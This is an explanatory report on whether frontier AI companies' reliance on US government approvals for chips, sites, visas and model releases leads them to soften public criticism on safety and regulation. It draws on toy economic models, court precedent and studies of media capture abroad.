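# Does dependence on US government approvals soften what AI companies say about safety and regulation?

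## What AI companies need from the executive branch

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They depend on the US executive branch (the president, the White House staff and the departments and agencies under them) for licences to send chips abroad, land and power for data centres, help against state laws and, since 2026, freedom to release their own models. One claim is that this dependence softens what they say in public about safety and regulation. This could happen without a deal or a threat, because a chief executive with an application pending may simply decide to hold off on criticising the people who will rule on it.

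When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares in October 2026, it told investors that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It also said it expects to keep speaking out (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company therefore sees a risk in disagreeing openly but has not gone quiet. The warning is only modest evidence of that risk, because companies going public commonly disclose risks of every sort, according to Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida and is cited in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

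The timing makes it seem plausible that dependence on government approvals has softened what AI companies say about regulation. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* described companies in chips, computing and data centres seeking permission to build across the country while the White House largely dictated AI policy. According to the same article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had come to Washington a few years earlier in support of broad regulation. But in the intervening years OpenAI also became a much larger business and a president hostile to AI regulation took office, and these changes may explain a shift in the company's position instead.

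### Chips, power, sites and a free hand

AI companies' dependence on the executive branch starts with how much they spend. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Of that, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate of $16.96 billion a quarter. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* names the largest suppliers: SpaceX (which owns xAI) at up to $120.5 billion, Amazon at about $110 billion and Google at an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion. Anthropic must make many of these payments regardless of how much capacity it uses. Delays in getting power for a site or clearance for a model are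 therefore expensive even if no official refuses anything, because Anthropic has to keep paying while it waits.

Suppliers own much of that capacity and have to obtain the permits themselves, so a refusal to a supplier can also affect a lab. The chips come mostly from Taiwan. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors that trade restrictions, tension with China and power-grid failures could interrupt its supply, and that access to electricity and water was also a risk. The federal government has some influence over each of these, though it shares authority over power and land use with states, utilities and local governments.

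Governments and investors in the Gulf offer AI companies capital, energy and sites, but a data centre there is of little use without advanced American chips. Exporting those chips requires US government approval, either through individual licences or through a standing exception like the one the Commerce Department wrote for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026. Labs also need visas for many of the foreign workers they hire. Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, counts 219 approved beneficiaries of H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled foreign workers, at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026.

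AI companies also want legal uniformity. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the association's president, Matt Schruers, told a panel in December 2026 that companies want one consistent national standard. He argued that states may define the same product differently and that the cost falls hardest on small firms. A company can hold that view and still favour strict rules, so a lab's support for a national standard does not by itself show that it wants weak regulation.

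AI companies' newest need is permission to release a model, although there is almost no formal requirement to get it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The scheme is voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that it gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Within the month, however, the Commerce Department had placed export controls on two Anthropic models, and OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly because the government asked. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes both episodes as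 a turn towards ad hoc control.

### Who decides

The table lists the main approvals, and its last column covers officials' discretion. An approval is discretionary if officials may grant, delay, condition or refuse it under broad criteria with little review by courts. This matters because a discretionary approval gives a company more reason to care about an official's goodwill than an approval that follows from meeting published terms.

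| What a company needs | Who decides | How much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips for sites or customers abroad | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department | Very wide; courts have little power to review |
| Access to the interstate power grid and wholesale electricity | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Moderate; commissioners vote on a public record and courts review |
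| Data-centre sites on Energy Department land | Energy Department | Wide in choosing sites and developers; environmental law applies |
| Leases and rights-of-way on other public land | Interior Department | Moderate; statutes set limits, but officials control much of the pace |
| Lawsuits against state AI laws | Justice Department | Wide in choosing targets; courts decide the result |
| A statute overriding state AI laws | Congress | Outside the executive, though the president can propose, sign or veto |
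| Release of a new model | White House and Commerce Department | No general power to block; Commerce can apply export controls to a model |
| Sales to the government | Defense Department, General Services Administration and other buyers | Wide, within procurement law |
| Visas for foreign staff | Homeland Security and State Departments | Wide in individual cases, within statutory limits |

An export licence is BIS's permission to send a controlled item, such as an advanced AI chip, to a given destination and user. The exporter names the buyer and the intended use, and BIS consults other departments before granting the licence, refusing it or attaching conditions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies ordinarily challenge an agency in court. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame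 and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, according to licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November 2026. None of those chips had shipped as of May, so approval does not guarantee delivery.

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A federal statute can preempt state law, as can a valid regulation that an agency issues under a statute. A president cannot do so by signing an order, but he can direct the executive branch to work toward it. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these measures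 and reports an objection from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, that none of them carries the force of a statute.

The White House can give AI companies some relief from state regulation by pressing legislators informally, without federal preemption. In February 2026 it wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter may not have been the only reason the bill died.

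### Rules, comments and letters to one company

When an agency makes a formal rule, it usually publishes a proposal, requests comment, answers the main objections and issues a final text. The rule then covers everyone who meets its terms, and a court can strike it down if the agency exceeded its powers or ignored the evidence. On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, voted 2 to 0 to request comment on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC answered on 31 July that the agency had no power to preempt state law.

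A policy submission is a company's written answer to such a request. Submissions are among the best records of what the labs want, since several companies answer the same questions by the same date and under their own names. But the administration that reads them also decides on licences and sites, so a mild submission may reflect tact as easily as the company's real views, which makes it harder to use submissions to test whether dependence softens what companies say.

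A case-by-case decision skips most of this. An official can settle the matter for one company alone by sending it a letter, which is how Commerce lifted its controls on the Anthropic models. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a system of company-specific interventions and voluntary frameworks with few published standards, in which firms may have to deal with personalities and politics as much as with policy. The testing framework that followed the June order fits this description. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finished the framework in August but had not published it.

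Officials have good reasons to decide case by case. Whether a particular model can break into computer systems, or a particular foreign buyer will pass chips on to China, depends on specific facts, some of them secret, and a rulemaking can take longer than a model's useful life. But outsiders, and often the companies themselves, cannot easily tell whether a decision was made on the merits or as a reward or punishment.

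### Turning points since 2023

Federal policy has changed direction more than once.

- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which leads to reporting duties for developers of the largest models, covering their training runs and safety tests.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes that order on his first day in office. A day later he announces Stargate, a data-centre venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.
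- March to July 2025: The White House closes its comment round for the AI Action Plan, its strategy for the technology, and publishes the plan in July. In between, Commerce drops a Biden-era scheme for licensing AI chips worldwide, and the Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- December 2025: The administration agrees to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Trump signs the order against state AI laws.
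- Early 2026: The Defense Department labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that restricts the use of its products in defence work. In March the White House sends Congress a framework for a single national standard.
- June 2026: Trump signs the order on voluntary testing on the 2nd. Commerce restricts the two Anthropic models on the 12th and lifts the restriction on the 30th.
- July 2026: Commerce issues the UAE rule. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduce the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adding certain duties for developers of the largest models.
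- November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress. Trahan proposes rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws survive. Commerce issues an interim rule on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres.
- December 2026: Officials meet the signatories of a White House accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

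After the November election, AI companies have two sets of officials to please. The president still controls licences, contracts and sites, but any statute on state law must now pass a Congress whose new majority has promised to investigate AI companies. If the labs sound keener on regulation in 2027, they may have become less afraid of the White House, or they may only be trying to please Congress as well.

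### The companies compared

OpenAI's plans depend more on new construction than Anthropic's do, through Stargate in the US and projects in the UAE and Norway. This exposes OpenAI to government decisions on power, land and chip exports. Anthropic rents most of its capacity. It is more directly exposed through government contracts and government control over its models, and both have already affected it.

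Google and Meta can pay for data centres out of their advertising businesses, and Google designs its own AI chips, so they can wait longer for a permit than a company that depends on investors' money. The federal government still has power over both, and has brought antitrust suits against them. xAI is part of SpaceX, a large government contractor, and its interests in state law have matched the administration's. Both xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act before the state rewrote it. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is not a frontier lab, but it belongs in the comparison because it answers to the same licensing office and has a different commercial interest, which is to sell chips to as many countries as it can.

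What AI companies need from the government does not by itself explain their different positions on regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic both needed vast amounts of computing power in October 2025. That month, *Докато се бори с конкуренцията от OpenAI, Anthropic се изправя и срещу*, a Bulgarian report from Investor.bg relaying CNBC, described OpenAI as a White House partner lobbying for lighter rules. Anthropic had opposed the moratorium on state laws and endorsed SB 53, a California bill on transparency and incident reporting. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators by spreading fear. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI in 2020 to build safer AI, which could explain the companies' different positions at least as well as any difference in what they needed from Washington.

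## How an unspoken exchange of favours for restraint can work

Dependence on government approvals can soften what a company says only if someone at the company believes that criticism makes an approval less likely. Executives who need a discretionary approval can reach that conclusion without any threat or promise from officials, perhaps after watching a rival get into trouble. They then cut harsh criticism from a draft statement or leave it to a trade association, and officials may never learn that it was written.

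A company shows anticipatory restraint when it holds back, before any threat, because of what an official might do. In an implicit bargain, companies expect restraint or support to bring better treatment, and officials expect restraint from companies they have treated well, but neither side says so. Anticipatory restraint is easier to establish because it requires only a company's fear, while a bargain also requires officials to notice and respond.

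The U.S. Supreme Court described the same process in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co* (1988), a case about newspaper boxes. Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, let its mayor grant or refuse annual permits for newsracks on public property, on any further terms he thought necessary and reasonable. The local newspaper sued without applying for a permit. The Court ruled four to three that the mayor's discretion was unconstitutional. Justice Brennan wrote that a newspaper seeking a permit could easily feel pressure to endorse the mayor, or to stop criticising him, in order to get a quick and favourable answer. He argued that such discretion leads people to censor themselves even if the official never abuses it. The Court was reasoning about incentives, and did not find that the newspaper had softened its coverage.

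In June 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, an adviser to several frontier labs told Politico that companies seemed to be "walking on eggshells". They feared that lobbying too hard for clearer rules could invite export controls or other retaliation, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), which relayed the story. White House spokesperson Liz Huston defended the president's record, citing faster permits for AI infrastructure and his order against state AI laws. The adviser was anonymous and spoke about lobbying, not public statements on safety. The remark is evidence that companies fear retaliation, but it doesn't show that officials expect silence or reward it.

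### A simple model

Let p be the chance of approval if the company stays quiet, q the chance if it speaks, V the value of the approval and B the benefit of speaking. The company stays quiet when

B < (p − q) × V.

The benefit B includes influence over policy, customers' trust, the loyalty of staff who care about safety, and the leaders' wish to say what they think. Both p and q are the company's estimates, so a company can hold back because it wrongly believes that speaking out would affect officials' decision on its application, when they would have approved it anyway.

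In this example with invented numbers, a lab has applied for an export licence worth $2 billion in profit and is deciding what to say about a White House policy it dislikes.

| Statement | Chance of licence | Expected loss from speaking | Benefit of speaking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Mild criticism | 79% | $20 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| Blunt criticism | 77% | $60 million | $40 million | −$20 million |

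The lab chooses mild criticism. Blunt criticism would lower its chance of approval by three percentage points, an expected loss of $60 million on an approval worth $2 billion. No outsider could detect a difference that small in a single decision. Any expected drop of more than two points would make blunt criticism worse than silence. When approvals are worth billions, a company can have reason to choose its words carefully even if it thinks retaliation is unlikely.

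The result also depends on how the penalty grows with the criticism. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models how people decide how much dissent to express, given their desire to dissent, their boldness and the perceived risk of punishment. It compares uniform punishment with punishment proportional to the dissent. In the licensing example, the penalty rises with bluntness, which favours mild criticism. If any criticism carried a three-point penalty, the lab would say nothing, while another lab that valued blunt criticism at $70 million would still speak bluntly. A uniform penalty may therefore lead some companies to stay silent and others to speak bluntly, whereas a proportional penalty leads most to criticise mildly. The paper is about individuals facing an authority, and a company with shareholders and legal duties may weigh the risks differently.

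Repeated dealings make small penalties matter more. Suppose a lab must choose between blunt criticism and silence, and blunt criticism lowers its chance of getting the $2 billion licence by only one percentage point, an expected loss of $20 million. The benefit of speaking is $40 million, so the lab speaks. But suppose it will need a similar licence in each of four years, starting now, and officials remember what it said. The expected loss is then $80 million, or about $70 million if the lab discounts later years at 10 per cent, so it stays quiet. Repeated dealings can also favour speaking, because a reputation for candour may bring benefits year after year.

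Coordination across departments has a similar effect. Suppose the lab wants the $2 billion licence, a federal site worth $1.5 billion and clearance for a model worth $1 billion. If one blunt statement lowers the chance of each approval by one percentage point, the expected loss is $45 million, which is more than the $40 million benefit of making the statement. The lab therefore stays quiet, though it would have spoken if only one of the approvals had been at risk.

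It is less clear how well the White House coordinates its departments in practice. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) described AI companies negotiating with many agencies that sometimes disagree. A company can look for allies among them when they do. However, if a project needs every permission at once, a single offended agency may still be able to stop it.

### Why it matters who can be left out

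An excludable benefit is one the government can withhold from one company while giving it to rivals. Export licences, federal sites and contracts are all excludable. Preemption mostly isn't, because if Congress displaces state AI laws, a lab that attacked the White House gets the same relief as a lab that praised it.

When a benefit is excludable, officials can give a critic a lower chance of approval than a quiet company. With preemption, criticism hurts a company only if it makes the law less likely to pass. Suppose preemption is also worth $2 billion to the lab in the example, and the lab's opposition would lower the chance of passage by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected loss is $2 million, far less than the benefit of speaking. A lab whose testimony could stop the bill from passing would lose more, but that loss would be the ordinary result of opposing something it wanted, not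 a punishment.

Federal preemption of state AI laws can give labs a shared interest without committing any one of them to act on it. Every lab that wants a single national standard has a reason to want the president's efforts to succeed, but also a reason to leave supporting him to the other labs. *“Pay to Play” Politics Examined, with Lessons for Campaign-Finance Reform* (McChesney, 2002) describes this kind of free riding among large groups that might pay politicians to avoid a tax. Free riding is less of an obstacle for a handful of frontier labs, because they can watch one another and an official can quickly call each of them.

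The benefit a lab risks losing need not concern the subject of its criticism. If a lab opposed preemption of state law, officials could respond by delaying its chip export licence. A lab might therefore stay quiet about state law to protect its plans in the Gulf, even though officials can't use preemption itself to single it out. Congress can also make preemption help some companies more than others by writing thresholds into the bill.

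Losing a licence can hurt a lab more when its rival gets one than when both lose out, because the lab may lose customers as well as chips. The administration's AI export programme also gives selected firms faster licence reviews, access to credit and government advocacy, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).

### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

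An agency can penalise a lab for criticism by delaying its approval. If criticism adds six weeks to a review, and each month of waiting costs the lab $30 million, the lab loses about $45 million even when approval is certain. The delay is hard to recognise as punishment because honest reviews can be slow too.

When the approval process is opaque, a company has to guess what officials will hold against it. Saif Khan, who advised the Commerce Department under President Biden, called the Trump administration's process for releasing models "opaque, almost vibes-based", as The Next Web reported. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats made a similar complaint in August 2026, on the day that AI companies met the White House to discuss its framework for testing models. These critics are political opponents of the administration,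 but the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group that represents leading AI companies, also asked for a formal process. However, if approvals look random, a company has little reason to think that keeping quiet will help.

Court review weakens the pressure on companies to hold back criticism if judges can tell retaliation from an honest refusal. In the Lakewood case, which concerned a mayor's power over annual permits for newspaper racks, the U.S. Supreme Court explained why this is difficult without published standards. An official can come up with a respectable reason after refusing, and a company that sues may win only after the opportunity has passed. Annual permits made the problem worse because the mayor could base each renewal on what the newspaper had already printed.

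That ruling probably gives AI companies little protection when they seek export licences for chips. It covers licensing schemes closely connected with expression, such as permits for newspaper boxes or parades. The Court noted that earlier cases had required coal mining, railway and dairy companies to challenge a law as officials applied it to them. An export licence for chips looks more like a mining permit than a newspaper-box permit, and courts have little power to review export licensing anyway. A permit to release a language model might be closer to a newspaper-box permit, since the model's output is largely text, but officials have mostly avoided creating a formal permit that a court could examine.

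A company with good alternatives to a government approval risks less by speaking bluntly. It may be able to build on private land, buy computing from a supplier that already has its permits, or wait, as Google and Meta can. Each alternative lowers V, the value of the approval.

A company has less reason to please an official who is about to leave, but leaving a post does not always end that person's influence. Although David Sacks had given up his official role as the president's AI adviser by May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that he continued to influence the administration's AI policy.

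### Why an unwritten deal might hold

No court will enforce a bargain that neither side has stated. Economists use the term "relational contracts" for informal agreements that rest on the value of future dealings. In *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) argue that these agreements last only if each side expects to lose more from the damaged relationship than it would gain by breaking its word.

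In the simplest case, let g be the one-time gain from breaking the agreement, s the yearly surplus from keeping it compared with the next best arrangement, and r the interest rate. If the relationship would otherwise continue indefinitely, the agreement holds when g is no larger than s/r. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab would gain $40 million from speaking out and that good relations with the White House are worth $5 million a year more to it than its alternatives. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, those relations are worth $50 million, so the lab stays quiet. If a new supplier abroad cuts the yearly surplus to $3 million, the relations are worth only $30 million, and the lab speaks out. Baker and colleagues found similarly that within firms, a good enough fallback can make an informal agreement impossible to sustain.

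Officials must also want to keep their side of the exchange, and they have many reasons not to. A national security official may insist on restricting a friendly company's model, or the government may badly need a product made by a critic. According to The Next Web, the AI industry had donated heavily to elect Trump on the promise that he would leave the technology alone. Yet in June 2026 his administration pressed OpenAI to restrict a launch. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that the sudden removal of leading American models from foreign use showed that decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind the export programme. Companies that can't rely on a reward have less reason to hold back criticism to earn it. They may still keep quiet for fear that criticism would bring something worse, but "anticipatory restraint" describes that better than "bargain",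 because only the companies are keeping to any understanding.

Gibbons and Henderson (2016) argue that the parties to a relational contract have to solve two problems, credibility and clarity. Both sides must believe the promise and know what it covers. A lab may not know whether officials would count a technical objection to a chip rule as disloyalty, or only an attack on the president. Baker and colleagues are wary of the word "implicit" because it suggests vagueness, when the parties often need to understand the terms clearly. Kahn (2026), in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*, described a standard playbook for technology executives trying to win favour with the administration, and said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not followed it. This is some sign of a shared understanding in Washington, but a journalist's description does not establish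 that officials reward executives who follow the playbook.

Punishing one company can warn others, which helps explain why an official might do it even when it also hurts the official. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) models a long-lived player who asks a series of short-lived targets for a favour, one after another. Granting the favour costs a target m. If the target refuses, the long-lived player can inflict a loss of r at a cost of c to itself. With no threat, a target wants a payment of at least m. If punishment is certain to follow a refusal, the target will accept m − r. The player punishes because later targets are watching and don't know whether it is naturally vindictive.

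The paper's numerical illustration has ten targets, with m equal to 3 and r equal to 1.3. The first six targets accept a payment of 1.7. After that the payment rises, because fewer targets remain to impress and punishment becomes less likely. Two targets and a slight suspicion of vindictiveness are enough to lower the payment. One of the paper's applications is a corrupt judge who passes harsh sentences on defendants who don't pay, so that later defendants will pay more.

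If the White House is the long-lived player and the labs are its targets, punishing one lab should quieten the others, and their restraint should fade as the president's term runs out. The fit is imperfect because frontier labs also expect to outlast any administration, and they can hit back through the courts, Congress or the press. A lab may also worry that the next president could resent its closeness to the current one.

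### Neighbouring ideas

Bribery, the crudest comparison, means offering or giving an official something of value to influence an official act. In the implicit bargain nobody makes an offer, and the company may do no more than leave a sentence out of a comment letter. Jawboning is informal pressure by officials on private parties to change what they say or carry, without formal legal action. An official who calls a lab and asks it to withdraw a statement is jawboning. The lab might comply because of a pending licence, but unlike in the implicit bargain, the official has made a request, and someone can later testify to it.

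McChesney's idea of rent extraction comes closer. He argues that companies often pay politicians to avoid harm rather than to obtain special favours. Legislators introduce what they call "juice bills", collect contributions from the industries that would suffer, and let the bills die. He says licences create another opening for such demands. McChesney suggests that a company barred from giving cash might instead offer an endorsement, or agree not to oppose a bill it would normally fight. Silence about AI policy would fit his account well. The main difference is intent. A politician who extracts rents creates or maintains a threat to profit from it, while an official whose licence decision frightens a lab may be thinking only about China. McChesney is a critic of large government, and much of his evidence is press anecdotes about legislators, so it does not show how often officials in the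 executive branch behave this way.

In regulatory capture, by contrast, companies influence the officials who regulate them. The economist George Stigler argued that firms like regulation that keeps competitors out, and Coglianese's essay on Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* gives the examples of rules that require approval for new trucking routes or new airlines. A lab trying to capture its regulators might call loudly for strict rules that only large companies can afford to follow, as Sacks accused Anthropic of doing. Under an implicit bargain, a lab would instead go quiet about strict rules that the White House dislikes.

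Companies can also put pressure on officials. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models interest groups that harass policymakers until even honest ones choose bad policies. Di Tella told ProMarket that the threat could be a smear campaign or long litigation, and that he knew officials who took no money and still could not deliver good regulation. The AI industry also has influence over the White House, though persuasion is not the same as a threat. In May 2026 Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg telephoned Trump as part of a campaign against a planned executive order on AI, and Fortune reported that Trump backed off. If companies helped to write a policy, that is enough to explain why they don't criticise it.

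Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for choosing to express a different preference from the one a person would express without social pressure, as Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* explains. The term describes the outcome and not how it comes about, so a lab that endorses a policy it privately thinks dangerous would be falsifying its preferences whether the reason was a licence, its investors or public opinion. The concept is harder to apply to companies than to people. A lab's policy staff, researchers and chief executive may disagree, so it may have no single private view to compare with its public one.

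Finally, a lab may rarely criticise the White House because it agrees with its policies. It may sincerely think that state laws are a mess, that China is the greater danger, or that early rules would be badly drafted. Lighter regulation would also save it money whether or not it needed a licence.

### Telling the bargain from sincere agreement

A company that stays quiet and gets its licence may be holding back criticism in return for approval, or it may agree with the government. An absence of retaliation also fits both explanations, since officials have nobody to punish if every company has already held back. Useful evidence has to come from comparisons in which a company that agrees would behave differently from one that is holding back.

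| Comparison | If the bargain is at work | If the company sincerely agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Before, during and after an application | Criticism softens while the application is pending | Tone does not follow the licensing calendar |
| More and less dependent companies | Those with the most at stake in excludable approvals retreat furthest from their earlier positions | Positions follow founders' beliefs and reasons the company can point to |
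| Different subjects | Restraint is greatest on policies and people the White House cares about | The same reasoning appears across subjects, including awkward ones |
| Different audiences | Criticism is sharper in private, anonymously, through trade groups or before state legislatures | The company says much the same everywhere |
| Before and after a rival's punishment | Other companies soon become quieter | Other companies keep their positions, and some may object to the punishment |
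| Before and after a change in who holds power | Positions move towards those of the new officials | Positions survive the change |

Comparing what a lab says before and after an approval works best when the approval is a one-off, because a lab that will need another licence next year has reason to stay quiet after this year's arrives. Comparing companies is harder, because the labs that need the most chips and power also tend to have the most to gain from light regulation. Both may increase as a lab expands, so its position could soften even if it had no fear of officials.

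Comparing what a lab tells different audiences avoids some of these problems. If a lab tells a state legislature in March that incident reporting should be mandatory, and in the same month tells the White House that voluntary reporting is enough, a change in its beliefs or finances probably doesn't explain the difference. The lab might still think that states and the federal government should do different things, so the two statements would have to be about nearly the same question.

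If a lab openly criticises the White House while its application is pending, that counts against the strong claim that dependence silences every lab. It doesn't rule out the model, because the lab may gain enough from speaking to accept the risk. Outsiders cannot observe that gain directly, so the most informative cases are those where a lab showed what it wants to say by saying it repeatedly when it needed less from the government.

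## Approvals and corporate speech in other industries

Economists have measured whether government favours change what companies say, though not in the AI industry. Their best evidence comes from newspapers, which publish daily, so researchers can measure how much space a scandal gets. US evidence is more recent and consists mostly of individual cases, in which the companies usually deny that a pending approval influenced them.

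### Advertising and scandal in Argentina

Argentina's state news agency, Télam, placed most of the national government's advertising and had almost complete freedom to choose which newspapers received it. *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (Di Tella and Franceschelli, 2011) compared that spending with front-page coverage of government corruption in the country's four main newspapers from 1998 to 2007. A research assistant measured how much of each front page dealt with scandals involving the administration then in office, producing 466 monthly observations that covered 101 scandals.

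They estimated the equation

F = αA + newspaper effect + month effect,

where F is the number of front pages a newspaper gave to corruption in a month and A is the government's advertising in that newspaper, in millions of pesos. The newspaper effect removes lasting differences between papers, and the month effect removes anything that affected all four at once, such as a busy month for scandals. The estimate of α was −1.99, meaning that an extra million pesos of advertising went with about two fewer front pages on corruption.

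Some of this link reflected shared ideology rather than an exchange, since presidents advertised more in newspapers that shared their views, and those newspapers gave their scandals less space. Di Tella and Franceschelli assumed that ideological affinity would change little during a single presidency, so they added a separate effect for each pairing of newspaper and president. The estimate fell by more than half, to −0.87, but remained statistically significant. At that estimate, a one-standard-deviation rise in monthly advertising (260,000 pesos) was associated with 0.23 fewer front pages on corruption.

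Advertising had no significant relationship with coverage of scandals in the police, the church and the trade unions, so the newspapers weren't simply losing interest in scandal. It also had no robust relationship with how soon a newspaper first reported a government scandal. The newspapers seem to have given government scandals less space without hiding them, perhaps because hiding them would have driven away too many readers.

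The study does not establish that advertising caused the lighter coverage. Officials may have disliked placing advertisements beside corruption stories, or scandals may have raised circulation and attracted private advertisers who took the government's space. Di Tella and Franceschelli found a significant relationship for only two of the four newspapers when they looked at each separately, and for only one president, Néstor Kirchner. Their method compares newspapers with one another, so it would miss any restraint that all four shared equally. Comparing AI companies with one another would have the same problem if every lab has become quieter.

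The order of events is clearer in a case from Argentina's Neuquén province. In December 2002 the newspaper *Río Negro* covered a bribery scandal that implicated the governor, and the province withdrew nearly all its advertising that month. Argentina's Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the province had violated the newspaper's right to free speech. The case shows officials punishing a critic, but *Río Negro* had published the story anyway.

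### A broken friendship in Hungary

*Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2017) has better evidence of causation because media owners in Hungary gained and lost political connections on known dates. Until 2015, most right-wing media belonged to the business group of Lajos Simicska, a former roommate of the prime minister, Viktor Orbán. They fell out publicly in February of that year. Szeidl and Szucs compared advertising by state-owned firms with advertising by private firms, using the private firms as a benchmark for how spending would look if only audiences mattered.

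| Event | Advertising by state-owned firms | Corruption coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Simicska's group buys *Metropol*, a free tabloid, in 2011 | *Metropol*'s share of print advertising rises from 20% to 50% in a month | Not measured |
| Simicska and Orbán fall out in February 2015 | The share going to Simicska's two newspapers falls from 60% to 20% | Rises in *Magyar Nemzet*, his main daily |
| A group linked to an Orbán ally buys the news site Origo in 2016 | Origo's share rises sharply | Falls compared with Index, a rival site |

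Private firms did not shift their advertising in the same way, which makes a sudden change in audiences an unlikely explanation. Shared ideology is also a poor explanation, because state-owned firms shifted their billboard advertising too, and billboards have no editorial line for a government to support. Simicska's group bought several billboard companies in 2009, and after the right won the 2010 election, these companies' share of state-owned firms' billboard advertising rose from 30% to over 80%.

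Szeidl and Szucs measured coverage by the share of articles that mentioned at least one corruption scandal. After the break, this share rose by 1.25 percentage points in *Magyar Nemzet* compared with a right-wing daily that Simicska did not own. Before the break, the share was noticeably higher in the main left-wing daily than in *Magyar Nemzet*, but the gap almost closed afterwards.

However, Simicska lost the advertising and his friendship with Orbán at the same time. He insulted Orbán in interviews on the day of the break, and several senior journalists at *Magyar Nemzet* resigned that day. Even if the advertising had continued, the newspaper might have pursued corruption stories because Simicska was angry or because its staff had changed. Szeidl and Szucs find it implausible that owners ignored so much revenue, and they note that the owners favoured after 2015 had no known personal closeness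 to Orbán. Their evidence that speech changes with favours is still the strongest here, because it covers both the loss of a connection and the gain of one.

### Donations and tariff exemptions

A study of US tariff exemptions offers evidence that politics can affect discretionary approvals. From 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative imposed tariffs on most Chinese imports and let companies apply for exemptions product by product. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 7,015 applications, of which 1,022 succeeded, and tested whether donations in the 2016 election cycle predicted the outcome. Companies could hardly have made those donations to win exemptions, because the tariffs came at least two years later.

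When a company's donations to Republicans, relative to its assets, rose by one standard deviation, its chance of approval rose by 3.94 percentage points. The same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points. Only 14.6% of applications succeeded overall, so these are large effects. The results held after accounting for the companies' home states, their industries and the number of jobs at stake. Applications that met the official criteria also did better, so politics was not the only factor.

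The study provides real-world estimates of the gap between p and q in the model of a company deciding whether to speak. Fotak and colleagues estimate from stock prices that an exemption was worth about $51 million to the median company. A fall of 3.40 percentage points in the chance of approval therefore costs about $1.7 million per application, or $34 million for a company with almost 20 applications, the average number.

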